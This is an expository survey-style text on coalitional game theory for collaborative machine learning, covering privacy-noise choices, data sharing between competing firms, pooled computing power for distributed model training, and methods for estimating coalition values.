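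Suppose three parties each have c = 0.25, with σ² = 1 and f = 1. If each party chooses its own ε, it picks 1.21 and has a burden of 1.09, so it would rather stay out. If an organiser sets ε at 1.75 for everyone, the burden falls to 0.99 and all three join. Adding less noise improves everyone's estimate, but a party choosing for itself counts only its own share of the improvement. It therefore adds too much noise, and the collaboration fails even though everyone could have gained. Bassily and colleagues' own illustration uses c = 1, where the organiser's choice also lowers the burden, but not by enough for anyone to prefer joining.

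In the analysis of large numbers of parties, each party's privacy cost is a power of the coalition's size, f(k) = k^α. If parties choose their own noise, a coalition can greatly improve on working alone only when α is below −½, so that a party's privacy cost falls quickly as others join. This can happen when members' data are combined securely before anyone sees them. If the organiser sets one noise level for everyone and the parties decide only whether to join, large improvements are possible for any α below ½, and the total burden is within a constant factor of what an organiser with complete control could achieve. Letting parties choose their own noise therefore causes more of the loss than letting them stay out.

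The organiser still has to consider the most reluctant party. In another of their examples, four parties have c = 0.1 and a fifth has c = 0.4, with α = 0. The total burden is lowest at a common level of ε = 1.71, but the fifth party would then have a burden of 1.02 and would leave. If ε is lowered to 1.6, the fifth party's burden falls to just under 1, so it would stay, and the total rises only from 3.05 to 3.06.

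Bassily and colleagues allow only one coalition, which anyone can join under ordinary Nash stability. They also consider a version in which parties expect everyone to adjust their noise when a newcomer arrives. A member can then block the newcomer only if the member would rather leave the enlarged coalition than stay in it. This veto is weaker than the one in individual stability, where a member can block anyone whose arrival would make it worse off.

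### What the parties need to know

All these results depend on information that real parties may not have. Donahue and Kleinberg assume that everyone knows how many samples each party has and roughly how μ/σ² compares with these numbers. Bassily and colleagues assume that the parties know the variance of the data and one another's privacy costs. Hasan's coordinator needs to know the benefits and costs of every coalition, and the scheme gives parties no particular reason to report their costs truthfully.

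The variance between the parties' true means, σ², is especially hard to learn in advance. Suppose μ is again 10, and three hospitals with 8 samples each believe that σ² is 1. They expect pooling to reduce their error from 1.25 to 1.08. If σ² is actually 2, the threshold is 5 samples instead of 10, and pooling raises their error to 1.75. The hospitals could estimate σ² by comparing their averages, but three averages give only a rough estimate, and sharing them already requires some cooperation. A trial period with the right to leave may therefore be more useful than a precise calculation. Each hospital could keep some of its patients' records out of training and use them to test whether the shared model is better than its own.

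## Parties that compete with one another

So far, a coalition's value has depended only on its members. This assumption works for hospitals in different regions, but not for parties that compete for the same customers or patients. Suppose hospitals A and B are in the same city, and each loses patients worth 1 when the other trains a joint model with C. B is worth 4 if A and C work separately and 3 if they work together, so v(B) has no single value.

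When A and C pair up, they gain 0.5 but B loses 1, and the total falls from 11 to 10.5. Complete separation now has the largest total of any coalition structure, but A and C would still gain by leaving it. In the original game, a coalition could not gain from such a move without raising the total.

### The partition function

In 1963, Robert Thrall and William Lucas introduced a more general description, the partition function, in *N-Person Games in Partition Function Form*. It assigns a value v(S; π) to each coalition S within each coalition structure π that contains it. For hospital B alone, the value is v({B}; {A}, {B}, {C}) = 4 when A and C are separate and v({B}; {A,C}, {B}) = 3 when they form a coalition.

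This takes ten values instead of seven with three parties, and 562,595 instead of 1,023 with ten. A harder problem is that these values no longer determine whether a coalition would gain by leaving. If B leaves a coalition of all three, it gets 4 or 3 depending on what A and C do next, so B has to predict their response.

### Three firms in one market

The loss of 1 is an arbitrary figure. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, derive such losses from a model with three parts:

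- The market: what customers will pay and how firms choose their output or prices.
- The effect of data: how much a better model lowers a firm's costs or improves its product.
- The negotiation: which data-sharing agreements the firms can make, and in what order.

The running example is a city with a few taxi companies. More data on trips and traffic would help each company schedule its drivers, but sharing its own data would also help its rivals.

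In their main version, firm i produces a quantity qᵢ at a cost of cᵢ per unit, and its price is 1 − qᵢ − γ × (the total output of the other firms). The number γ measures how similar the products are. At γ = 0, the firms don't affect one another, and as γ approaches 1, customers regard the products as interchangeable. Each firm chooses the quantity that maximises its profit given what the others produce, which economists call Cournot competition. With m firms, the result is

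qᵢ = [2 − γ − (2 + γ(m − 2))cᵢ + γ × (sum of the other firms' costs)] / [(2 − γ)(2 + γ(m − 1))]

and firm i's profit is qᵢ². A firm earns more when its own costs fall and less when a rival's costs fall, because the rival then produces more and pushes down the firm's price.

Data lower the cost per unit according to c = a + b/n^β, where n is the number of records and β is smaller for harder learning tasks. Suppose three firms have one unit of data each, with a = 0.2, b = 0.2 and β = 1. The cost is 0.40 for a firm alone, 0.30 for two that pool and about 0.267 for three. If γ = 0.8, the profits are:

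| Coalition structure | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3} | 0.0278 | 0.0278 | 0.0278 |
| {1,2}, {3} | 0.0454 | 0.0454 | 0.0168 |
| {1,2,3} | 0.0415 | 0.0415 | 0.0415 |

Firm 3's profit falls by 40% when firms 1 and 2 pool their data, although its own costs stay the same. Admitting firm 3 would lower the costs of firms 1 and 2 further, but they prefer to exclude it because they would lose more from facing a stronger rival than they would gain from the lower costs.

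Firm 3 could pay the other two to admit it, since it would gain 0.0247 by joining and they would lose only 0.0077 between them. But when firms can pay one another, some pair can always do better by leaving, as in Maschler's example. The three firms earn 0.1245 together, and giving every pair at least the 0.0907 it could earn on its own would take 0.1361.

### Predicting how the others regroup

The most cautious assumption is that the other firms will regroup in whatever way is worst for those that leave. The alpha-core is the set of coalition structures that no group would leave under this assumption. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's version, firms do not pay one another, and a group breaks away only if every member would gain however the remaining firms arranged themselves.

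Less cautious assumptions can give different answers. Suppose the three firms have 10, 4 and 1 units of data, and everything else is as before:

| Coalition structure | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3} | 0.0653 | 0.0532 | 0.0111 |
| {1,2}, {3} | 0.0638 | 0.0638 | 0.0096 |
| {1}, {2,3} | 0.0502 | 0.0430 | 0.0430 |
| {1,3}, {2} | 0.0498 | 0.0386 | 0.0498 |
| {1,2,3} | 0.0478 | 0.0478 | 0.0478 |

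Firm 1 might leave its pair with firm 2, where it earns 0.0638, or firm 2 might leave the grand coalition, where it earns 0.0478.

| Assumption about the other firms | Firm 1 leaves the pair | Firm 2 leaves the grand coalition |
|---|---|---|
| They regroup in the worst way | Would get 0.0502, so stays | Would get 0.0386, so stays |
| Former partners stay together | Would get 0.0653, so leaves | Would get 0.0386, so stays |
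| Former partners separate | Would get 0.0653, so leaves | Would get 0.0532, so leaves |
| They regroup in their own interest | Would get 0.0653, so leaves | Would get 0.0532, so leaves |

The alpha-core of this game contains two structures: {{1,2}, {3}} and complete separation. Tsoy and Konstantinov use a case of this kind to criticise the alpha-core. In the first structure, firm 1 stays with firm 2 only because it fears that firms 2 and 3 would otherwise pool their data. But firm 2 would earn less with firm 3 (0.0430) than alone (0.0532), so it has no reason to pool data with firm 3.

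They prove that the alpha-core always contains at least one structure in their model. If the firms are numbered from the largest dataset to the smallest, each i gives a structure in which firms 1 to i form one coalition and the rest form another. Of these structures, the one that gives firm 1 the highest profit is in the alpha-core. In both examples, it is {1,2}, {3}.

To see why, suppose that a group Q leaves and all the other firms respond by pooling their data. If Q includes a member of the large firms' coalition, that member can't earn more than firm 1 would in a coalition of the same number of the largest firms. Such a coalition would have at least as much data as Q, and its rivals would have no more than Q's rivals. Firm 1 already earns at least that much, and its partners earn the same. If Q consists only of smaller firms, leaving their coalition gives them no more data and can only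 strengthen their rivals.

This result relies on the firms in a coalition sharing all their data with one another. Tang, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026), in *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets*, let each firm give any fraction of its data to any other, and measure a firm's payoff by its share of a fixed market. They also assume the worst response, in which the outsiders share all their data among themselves. A stable exchange always exists if all customers choose the most accurate model, but may not exist if less accurate models also attract some customers.

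Suppose three firms' accuracy equals the amount of data they receive from others, and their market shares are proportional to accuracy. Firms 1 and 2 exchange all their data and each have half the market. Firm 3 can offer firm 1 all its data in return for a tenth of firm 1's data. If firm 1 accepts and stops exchanging data with firm 2, firm 1's share rises to 91%, firm 3's rises from zero to 9%, and firm 2's falls to zero. If all customers chose the best model, firm 3 would gain nothing from the deal. Tang and colleagues show that a stable exchange exists again if every coalition has to divide its revenue equally, because firm 1 would then refuse such an unequal deal.

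The rules of negotiation can also affect which coalition forms. Tsoy and Konstantinov consider a treaty that takes effect only if every firm signs, and one that any firm can join. With equal datasets, all three firms would sign either treaty, because refusing would leave a firm with 0.0278 or 0.0168 instead of 0.0415. Firms 1 and 2 would prefer to form a pair, but they cannot exclude firm 3 under either treaty. If the firms instead have 10, 4 and 1 units of data, firm 1 would refuse both treaties.

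In a third version, firms take turns proposing coalitions, from the largest firm to the smallest, and each anticipates the later decisions. Firms 1 and 2 form a coalition when the datasets are equal in size, and all three firms stay separate when the sizes are 10, 4 and 1.

### Similar products and difficult tasks

With only two firms, no outsiders can regroup, and Tsoy and Konstantinov can say exactly when both would agree to share everything. If γ is zero or negative, sharing always pays. If γ is positive, a firm gains only if its partner holds a large enough part of the combined data. Their conditions give these minimum shares:

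| Product similarity | Harder task (β = 0.5) | Easier task (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.2 | 20% | 24% |
| γ = 0.8 | 37% | 39% |

Firms are therefore more willing to share when their products differ. They are also more willing when the task is hard, because extra records are then worth more to a firm that already has many. Product similarity has a much larger effect than task difficulty in these examples. The threshold also rises when firms compete by setting prices, to 43% for γ = 0.8 and β = 1. In simulations with three and four firms, each repeated 10,000 times, the average coalition was smaller when products were more similar or the task was easier.

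These results depend on lower costs leading to more sales. When Tsoy and Konstantinov instead assumed that customers spend a fixed part of their income on two interchangeable products, the firm with more data always lost by sharing. In the main model, that firm gains partly because the whole market grows, so the firms need to know whether better models would bring in new customers or only move existing ones from one firm to the other.

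A large firm that would refuse to share all its data may still agree to share some. Suppose two firms have 10,000 and 4,000 records, with γ = 0.8 and β = 1. The smaller firm holds only 29% of the total, so the larger one would reject a full exchange. Tsoy and Konstantinov predict the result of bargaining by maximising the product of the two firms' gains. The smaller firm shares all its records and, by their approximate formula, the larger one shares about 8% of its own.

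Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, design a similar exchange for firms that compete on the quality of their predictions. A firm with a better model attracts more customers and sells to a larger share of them. In this exchange, the firm with the most data receives all the other firms' data, and each other firm receives just enough to raise its sales rate per visitor by the same proportion.

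For example, suppose a firm with n thousand records sells to a fraction n/(n + 1) of its visitors. The firm with 10,000 records receives all 4,000 of its rival's and raises its rate from 90.9% to 93.3%. To match this proportional increase, the smaller firm must raise its rate from 80% to 82.1%, which takes about 600 more records. If there are no other firms, market shares stay the same and both profits rise by 2.7%. Any firms outside the contract would lose customers, so the design removes the harm only among the firms that sign.

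Colin-Mourre and colleagues simulated this contract using booking data from the travel site Expedia, with two to ten firms holding 20,000 records in total. Profits rose by 8% to 68%, with the largest gains when the prediction task was hard and the firms had similar amounts of data. They also proved that no firm gains by hiding records if each extra record improves the model by less than the one before. That condition did not hold exactly in the booking data, but a single firm could gain at most 0.04% by hiding records. If two firms hid records, one could gain up to 1.4%.

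### Keeping help from reaching rivals

Some federated learning methods are stricter and rule out any help to a rival, including indirect help. Suppose firms 1 and 3 are rivals. If firm 1 helps firm 2 train its model and firm 2 then helps firm 3, what firm 2 learned from firm 1 can improve firm 3's model.

*FedCompetitors* (Tan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) prevents parties from helping their competitors, even through intermediaries, with a rule based on the saying "the friend of my enemy is my enemy". In a graph with an arrow from each party to every party it helps, no path may lead from one competitor to another. A central server considers the parties in turn, starting with those most useful to others, and chooses each one's helpers without creating a forbidden path.

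*Free-Rider and Conflict Aware Collaboration Formation for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) adds the rule that a party may receive help only if it also helps someone, to prevent free-riding. Its method, FedEgoists, first finds groups that contain no rivals. It divides these into smaller groups in which every member can help every other, directly or indirectly. It then merges groups when this increases the benefit without creating free-riders or putting rivals together.

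Chen, Wu and colleagues call the result optimal because no further merger of whole groups can improve it within the two rules. This condition is weaker than core stability, because members of different groups may still want to form a new group.

The experiments with FedEgoists used two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each divided among ten parties. Any two parties had a 5% to 40% chance of being rivals. FedEgoists had the highest average accuracy in 19 of 20 settings. The strongest alternative in every setting was for each party to train alone. FedEgoists led by less than one percentage point in seven settings, and its largest lead was 5 points. In the one setting it lost, it scored 27.6%, against 30.3% for training alone.

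A second test used the records of ten American hospitals to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. Chen, Wu and colleagues assumed that three pairs of large hospitals competed. They measured AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived:

| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Each hospital alone | 58.0% |
| Best alternative method | 72.6% |
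| FedEgoists | 74.8% |

FedEgoists placed eight hospitals in one group and two in another, while the alternative methods used three smaller groups. One hospital in the large group scored 56.9% with FedEgoists and 68.0% alone, although its results varied widely between runs. The rivalries in both tests were random or assumed, so the tests measure how well the models predict under such restrictions, but not whether the restrictions protect anyone's business.

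A complete ban can also prevent agreements that rivals would want. In the example with equal datasets, firms 1 and 2 sell very similar products, yet pooling raises each firm's profit from 0.0278 to 0.0454. *Cooperate to Compete* (Nguyen, Van Huynh and Pham, 2026) includes the loss from strengthening rivals in each party's payoff and uses payments to offset it, instead of imposing a ban. The parties decide how much artificial data to generate for a shared model, and those whose own models perform better receive compensation from the others. In simulations on three image datasets, stronger competition reduced both the amount of data generated and the parties' total payoff, while higher compensation raised both.

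### When effects on outsiders are small enough to ignore

A simple first question is whether the parties serve the same people. Tan and colleagues treat hospitals in different cities as independent and those in the same city as possible competitors. Hasan adds that coalitions can also affect one another by drawing on the same limited capacity, such as a shared computing service. If the parties serve different people and their coalitions don't share limited capacity, an ordinary characteristic function is probably adequate.

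If the parties do compete, the strength of competition determines how much is lost by ignoring it. In the example with equal datasets, lowering γ from 0.8 to 0.1 changes the results considerably:

| | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 3's loss when firms 1 and 2 pool | 40% | 3.5% |
| Profit of firms 1 and 2 as a pair, each | 0.0454 | 0.1028 |
| Profit of firms 1 and 2 with firm 3, each | 0.0415 | 0.1111 |

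Firms 1 and 2 would rather admit firm 3 at γ = 0.1, but their preference changes at γ = 0.5. Even a rough estimate of product similarity may therefore be enough to predict whether they would exclude firm 3.

Parties deciding whether to leave a coalition can calculate what they would get under the best and the worst regrouping of the others. If they would make the same choice in both cases, they don't need to predict how the others will regroup. With equal datasets and γ = 0.8, a firm that left the grand coalition on its own would get between 0.0168 and 0.0278. Both are below the 0.0415 it already has, so it would stay. With 10, 4 and 1 units of data, firm 1 would get between 0.0502 and 0.0653 by leaving firm 2. Its current profit of 0.0638 lies within this range, so the parties need to work out what firms 2 and 3 would do.

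Parties without a reliable market model can instead set a limit on the harm. Nguyen and colleagues describe a method by Wu and colleagues that distributes model improvements so that no participant's market share falls by more than an agreed amount. The limit covers only participants, so an organiser who also cares about firms outside the agreement would have to track those firms' market shares.

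## Pooling computing power

A laboratory may have enough data for the model it wants but too few processors to train it, while another has processors standing idle. When such parties pool machines instead of records, a coalition's value is the best result it can get from them:

v(S) = the highest value of any plan that the machines of S can carry out.

A plan assigns jobs to machines hour by hour. It may leave some machines idle, so adding a member can't lower v, and the game is monotone. If every finished job earns its own income, the game is also superadditive, for the same reason as when players pool budgets. If only the best single model counts, two coalitions that could each train the same model are worth less together than the sum of their separate values, unless merging lets them train a much better one.

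Data records can be reused after training, but an hour of processor time spent on one job cannot be used for another. The machine's owner also pays for the electricity and gives up any rent the machine could have earned. Unlike processor time, the trained model can be copied and shared among the parties. A party's payoff is therefore the value of its copy of the model, or its share of the income, minus the cost of the machine hours it supplied.

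### Diminishing returns, jumps and losses

A scaling law is a curve, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from the computing power spent on it. A common form is

loss = E + k / Cᵇ

where C is the computing power, E is a floor that more computing power can't remove, and k and b are constants. Suppose E = 2, k = 1.5 and b = 0.15, and three parties have one unit of computing power each. One party can reach a loss of 3.50, two can reach 3.35 and three 3.27. If a model that guesses at random has a loss of 11, the first party is worth 7.50, the second adds 0.15 and the third 0.08. The game is strongly subadditive.

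If anyone can download a free model, a coalition's gain should be measured against that model rather than against random guessing. Suppose the free model has a loss of 3.40. One party training alone then gains nothing, two together gain 0.05 and three together gain 0.13. The third party adds more than the second, so the game is convex for up to three parties, even though the scaling law is the same. A fourth party would add only 0.05, so the game is no longer convex with four.

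A coalition's value jumps at the point where it has enough hardware to start a training run. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier scheme in which every participant had to fit the whole model on its own hardware, so a party below that limit could contribute nothing. IOTA spreads the model's layers over many machines, so the members of a coalition only have to meet the minimum together.

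Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, used the same idea to train a model with 8.6 billion parameters. They split the model into seven stages, and each machine held one. Six machines can't complete a training step, however fast they are. The stage with the least capacity limits the speed of the whole run, so an eighth machine may add very little. If all machines and stages were equal, the speed would double only when a fourteenth machine joined.

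Slow links between sites waste computing power. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, report a run over ordinary internet connections in which machines worked for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates for 70 seconds. They spent 94.5% of their time computing, compared with 82% in an earlier run, INTELLECT-1. Avraham and colleagues got 63% as much training from each unit of computing power as a data centre would have, though mixed hardware and machines joining and leaving also contributed to the shortfall.

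At 63% efficiency, a party with five machines in one building gains from a partner only if the partner brings at least three more of the same kind. With two more, the seven pooled machines would do the work of 4.4, so the best plan would leave the partner's machines idle. These percentages depend on the software as well as the network. Lidin and colleagues compressed their updates more than 146-fold, and v would have been much lower without this compression.

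### A run that needs eight machines

Suppose a training run earns 10 and needs eight machines. A has five, B has four and C has three. A and B can complete the run with nine machines, and A and C with eight, but B and C have only seven. The coalitions {A,B}, {A,C} and {A,B,C} are therefore worth 10, and all others are worth 0.

In the core, A and B must receive at least 10 together, which leaves nothing for C. A and C must also receive at least 10 together, which leaves nothing for B, so A gets all 10. For the Shapley value, the party that brings the total to eight machines adds 10. A does this in the four joining orders where it comes second or third, while B and C do it in one order each.

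| Division | A | B | C | A and B together | A and C together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Shapley value | 6.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 8.33 | 8.33 |
| In proportion to machines | 4.17 | 3.33 | 2.50 | 7.50 | 6.67 |

A and either partner would object to the Shapley division, because they could drop the other partner and share its 1.67. If A and B dropped C, C would offer to replace B for a smaller share, and the bidding would stop only when A had all 10. B and C can prevent this by negotiating as one party. A then needs them as much as they need A, so any split between the two sides is in the core, and the Shapley value gives each side 5.

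A realistic version has to include the cost of running the machines. Suppose each machine could earn 0.5 in rent during the run, and the coalition rents out those it doesn't need. The core then gives A 8.5, B 2 and C 1.5, so B and C get what their machines could earn in rent. The Shapley value gives A 6.5, B 3 and C 2.5. A keeps its strong position, but B and C no longer lose by taking part.

Small communication losses between sites can change the result far more. Suppose the eight machines are needed for speed, and pooled machines lose 5.5% of their time to communication, as in Lidin and colleagues' run. A and C then have the equivalent of 7.56 machines, which is too few, while A and B have 8.5. A now needs B, so the two can split the 10 in any way. Without rent, the Shapley value becomes 5 for A, 5 for B and 0 for C. B's share has tripled, although no party's hardware has changed.

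### When every contributor may copy the model

Now suppose the run earns no money, but the model is worth 10 to each party that has a copy, and the parties don't compete. Giving all three the full model passes the stability test for copied models, as it does in every monotone game. Copies graded in proportion to Shapley values, worth 10 to A and 2.5 each to B and C, also pass, because A already has the best model and B and C can't train one without A.

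With full copies, the parties only have to divide the cost of the eight machines, which is 4 at 0.5 per machine. A and B would pay 2 each without C, but 1.33 each with it, so both want C to join. When the parties were dividing income, A had a reason to exclude C because C would have claimed a share.

The remaining problem is free-riding. A and C have exactly enough machines between them, so B would like a copy without supplying any machines. Requiring a minimum contribution would prevent this, as in the example with ten hospitals.

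### Sharing capacity between clouds

Cloud computing researchers have used coalitional games of this kind for some time, though mostly for serving customers rather than training models. In *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Resource Sharing in Clouds* (Zafari, Leung and colleagues, 2019), the players are cloud providers with storage, processors and network capacity. A coalition allocates its pooled resources to its members' customers. Its value is the sum of what the members gain from serving their own customers, serving one another's customers and meeting more of the requests.

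Zafari, Leung and colleagues (2020), in *Let's Share*, adapt this to edge clouds, which are small computing sites close to their users. Each provider serves its own customers first and offers only what is left. A communication cost reduces the value of sharing, and a provider doesn't share if that cost exceeds the gain.

Both papers claim to prove that the game is convex if no provider's utility falls when it allocates more resources. That assumption is too weak. It supports monotonicity, and the rest of the 2020 proof relies only on superadditivity, which doesn't imply convexity.

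The 2019 paper's own simulation is a counterexample. Provider 1 is short of capacity, and providers 2 and 3 have some to spare:

| Coalition | Provider 1 | Provider 2 | Provider 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 alone | 584.40 | – | – | 584.40 |
| 1 and 2 | 584.40 | 227.15 | – | 811.55 |
| 1 and 3 | 584.40 | – | 229.84 | 814.24 |
| All three | 584.40 | 205.11 | 202.30 | 991.81 |

Provider 3 adds 229.84 when it joins provider 1 but only 180.26 when it joins providers 1 and 2, because provider 2 has already met part of the demand.

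This also affects stability. Providers 1 and 2 together receive 789.51 in the grand coalition and 811.55 as a pair. Provider 1 gets 584.40 either way, so it has no reason to leave under the paper's assumption that providers can't transfer utility to one another. If they could, provider 2 could pay provider 1 a little to drop provider 3, and both would gain. A division in the core would then have to give provider 1 at least 633.98. The core is not empty in this example, though not because of convexity, and the proposed division is outside it if payments are allowed.

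### Pools and shared investment

*Pool Formation in Oceanic Games* (Kiayias, Koutsoupias and colleagues, 2025) studies a threshold game in which many pools can win. It models proof-of-stake blockchains, where holders of a digital currency pool their coins to qualify for rewards. A pool earns 1 if it is above a fixed size and 0 otherwise. Each player chooses a pool, and an arrangement is stable if no player gains by moving alone.

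A pool can easily be stable if parties can only leave one at a time. Suppose six parties have four machines each, a run needs eight, and each pool does one run, which earns 10. Three pairs would earn 30 in total, or 5 per party. A single pool of all six would earn only 10, or 1.67 per party, yet no party could gain by leaving on its own, because four machines earn nothing. Kiayias and colleagues note that a pool of all players is stable in this sense under any sharing rule if no player reaches the threshold alone. The pool is not in the core, however, because any pair could leave and earn 10 together.

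They therefore ask how many successful pools a stable arrangement can have. If each pool shares its reward in proportion to stake, some stable arrangement has the maximum possible number. With Shapley sharing, the best stable arrangement has at least three quarters of that number when a few large holders coexist with a mass of tiny ones, and at least half when there are no tiny holders. A holder can gain by splitting its stake between pools under proportional sharing, but not in the Shapley arrangements they identify. For computing power, the game model fits separate jobs that each earn their own income. It doesn't fit several pools training the same machine-learning model, because the second copy would add little.

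Parties can also invest together in new equipment. *From Individual to Shared Ownership* (Yu, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) considers three data-centre operators that build a solar plant. A coalition's value is the most it can save compared with buying all its power from the grid. This value is the solution to a linear program in which the members' hourly demands add up, and such games always have a non-empty core.

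Solving the program for the full group gives a price for demand in each hour, and each operator receives the total price of its own demand. These payments add up to v(N). No smaller group could save more on its own than its members receive at these prices, so no group can do better by leaving. The result would also hold for machine hours if jobs were divisible and each party brought its own demand. It doesn't apply to the eight-machine game, because three quarters of a run is worth nothing there.

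A coalition can be stable even when its members gain little from cooperating. With a subsidy, the three operators save $30.113 million together and $30.102 million separately, and the gain of $11,000 over 20 years would hardly cover the cost of the contract.

*Reusing Spare Vehicle Computing Capacity* (Patanè, Achir and colleagues, 2026) simulates a phone network that sends computing tasks to passing cars. The operator keeps half of the net income, and the cars share the rest in proportion to their energy costs. The paper proves that the core is never empty, but this follows from its definition of a coalition's value as the sum of amounts already assigned to its members. Merging coalitions then adds no value, so a stable division always exists. The definition also gives cars a value without the operator, although the paper says they could do nothing without it. The simulated earnings are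 more informative. A car makes $4.13 a month when ten cars are available and $0.87 when there are 200, because the cars compete for the same tasks.

### Training runs on pooled machines

Separate owners have now trained large models together. Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters, had at least 70 participants over the run, each expected to supply at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre chips. About 17 participants contributed to an average round, and the organisers capped each round at 20. The finished model scored about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023.

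The organisers measured contributions with a system called Gauntlet, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) had tested on a smaller model in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*. A validator applies one participant's update to the current model and records how much the loss falls on a sample of data. It ranks participants by these results over many rounds and pays them in digital tokens.

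This measures what an update adds by itself, not what it adds to the other updates. Two participants with identical updates would both get full credit, so Gauntlet checks separately for copying. It assigns each participant its own data and tests whether that participant's update helps more on those data than on a random sample.

In the 2025 version, payments are proportional to the square of each score, counted from the lowest score in the network. If three participants have scores of 2, 1 and 1, they receive 67%, 17% and 17%. If the two with the lower scores merge and score 2 together, their joint share rises from 33% to 50%. The designers chose this rule to encourage owners to put all their machines behind one strong entry instead of registering many weak ones. The rule also gives separate owners a reason to merge, even when merging doesn't improve the model.

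Anyone can download the model for free, including people who contributed nothing, so access to it gives nobody a reason to supply machines. The tokens are a divisible reward, and they have to cover the cost of doing so.

Avraham and colleagues' run, Pluralis-8B, took 40 days in May and June 2026 and used 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards. The system tracked the computation contributors supplied, and a public dashboard showed their scores and ranks. No contributor holds more than a part of the model, which is meant to prevent free copying and keep the model's value within the network that trained it. If the network sold access, the income could be divided, so the ordinary core would be the right test.

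Pluralis Research, the company behind the run, ran all of the first and last stages and part of every other stage on its own machines, so it held every part of the model. The contributors could not have finished without Pluralis, but it had trained alone for the first 5,000 steps. In the game, Pluralis was a necessary party, and a division that gave it everything would be in the core.

The two designs also differ in what a departing group can take with it. Every Covenant-72B participant had a complete copy of the current model, so a group with enough machines could have left and continued training it. The later the group left, the less training would have remained. A group of Pluralis-8B contributors would have had to start again without the first and last stages.

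There is no evidence on whether such coalitions are stable. A test would need estimates of what groups of contributors could have trained by themselves, what their machines cost to run and could have earned elsewhere, and what the rewards were worth to them. The published scores measure contributions to the actual run, not these quantities. Turnover is a poor substitute. Pluralis-8B had 669 arrivals and 607 departures, but a machine may leave because it fails or because its owner wants it back, and neither means that a group had found a better coalition.

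## Estimating coalition values and searching for the best grouping

Determining whether a group of contributors, such as hospitals that pool data, would have left a pooled run requires estimating what the group could have trained by itself. Each value of v is the score of a trained model, so a complete table of values takes one training run per coalition, and each new party roughly doubles the number of coalitions.

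| Parties | Coalitions | Coalition structures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 115,975 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 52 trillion |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | about 8.5 × 10²³ |

Sandholm, Larson and colleagues (1998), in *Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees*, give a rule for the last column. The nth party can join any of the k coalitions that the others have formed, or it can start a new one. The number of ways to divide n parties into k coalitions is therefore

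S(n, k) = k × S(n − 1, k) + S(n − 1, k − 1).

For three parties, this gives 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 structures.

If each model takes an hour to train, one machine needs 43 days for ten parties and 120 years for twenty. Once the organiser has the coalition values, comparing structures takes only additions, so it is much easier than the last column suggests, and training is usually the bottleneck.

Without a central party, the members can share the work. If each one trained a model for every coalition it belongs to, ten parties would do 5,120 training runs for only 1,023 coalitions. Payne and Riley avoid this duplication by placing the parties in a circle and rotating each pattern of members around it. With three hospitals, A trains {A} and {A,B}, B trains {B} and {B,C}, C trains {C} and {C,A}, and one of them also trains the joint model. Each party values only coalitions it could join, because it would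 have little reason to value the others carefully. But A could still exaggerate v({A}) to raise its own share. For a similar problem in the search for structures, Sandholm and colleagues suggest having one party repeat another's work at random and collect a fine if it finds a false report.

### Sampling joining orders

The Shapley value is an average over joining orders, so a random sample of orders gives an estimate. For each sampled order, the organiser trains a new model each time a party joins and credits that party with the change in value. Each party's estimate is its average credit over the sampled orders. Like the exact values, the estimates add up to v(N).

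The error depends on how much a party's contribution varies between orders. Hospital A's contribution averages 2.58 with a standard deviation of 1.59, so 100 random orders give a standard error of 0.16. C's contribution varies much less, so its standard error would be only 0.02. Halving either error takes four times as many orders.

Each order after the first needs at most n − 1 new models, because every order ends with the same grand coalition. For ten parties, 100 orders need up to 901 models, which saves little compared with training all 1,023, one for every coalition. For twenty parties, 100 orders need at most 1,901 models instead of more than a million.

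### Predicting values from a sample

Wang, Yang and Jia (2021), in *Improving Cooperative Game Theory-Based Data Valuation via Data Utility Learning*, train models for a sample of coalitions and use the results to predict v for other coalitions. They represent each coalition as a row of zeros and ones, with a one for each member, and fit a small neural network that predicts v from these rows. They then calculate the Shapley value or the least core, using measured values of v where they have them and predictions elsewhere.

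They tested this on 15 records from a dataset of flower measurements, few enough to train on every subset and get exact answers. With about 500 of some 32,000 values measured, the predictions greatly reduced the error in both the Shapley value and the least core. A simpler predictor, a linear regression with interaction terms, did poorly because it could not represent how larger groups of records interact.

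The three-hospital table shows how such an error arises. Suppose the organiser knows the values of single hospitals and pairs, and assumes no interactions beyond pairs. The predicted value for all three is the sum of the pair values minus the sum of the single-hospital values, 20 − 11 = 9, but the true value is 8.5. Every hospital's Shapley value is then too high by 0.17.

Wang and colleagues prove that prediction errors add little to the error in the Shapley value if they are spread smoothly over the possible patterns of error. Systematic errors can add more. For instance, if the sample contains few coalitions with both A and C, the predictor may miss the gain from combining them, and making more predictions will not correct this.

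### Bounding values in a subadditive game

If v is subadditive, the organiser can bound the values it has not measured. *Active Value Querying to Minimize Additive Error in Subadditive Set Function Learning* (Černý, Úradník et al., 2026) starts with the values of the single parties and the grand coalition. An unmeasured coalition S can't be worth more than the total value of any set of measured coalitions that together make up S. It also can't be worth less than the value of a larger measured coalition containing S minus the upper bound on the value of that coalition's other members.

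If v is also monotone, the limits become tighter. S is worth at least as much as any measured coalition inside it, and at most as much as any measured coalition that contains it. Suppose parties 1, 2 and 3 are worth 6, 5 and 4 alone and 9 together:

| Coalition | Limits if v is subadditive | Limits if v is also monotone |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | 5 to 11 | 6 to 9 |
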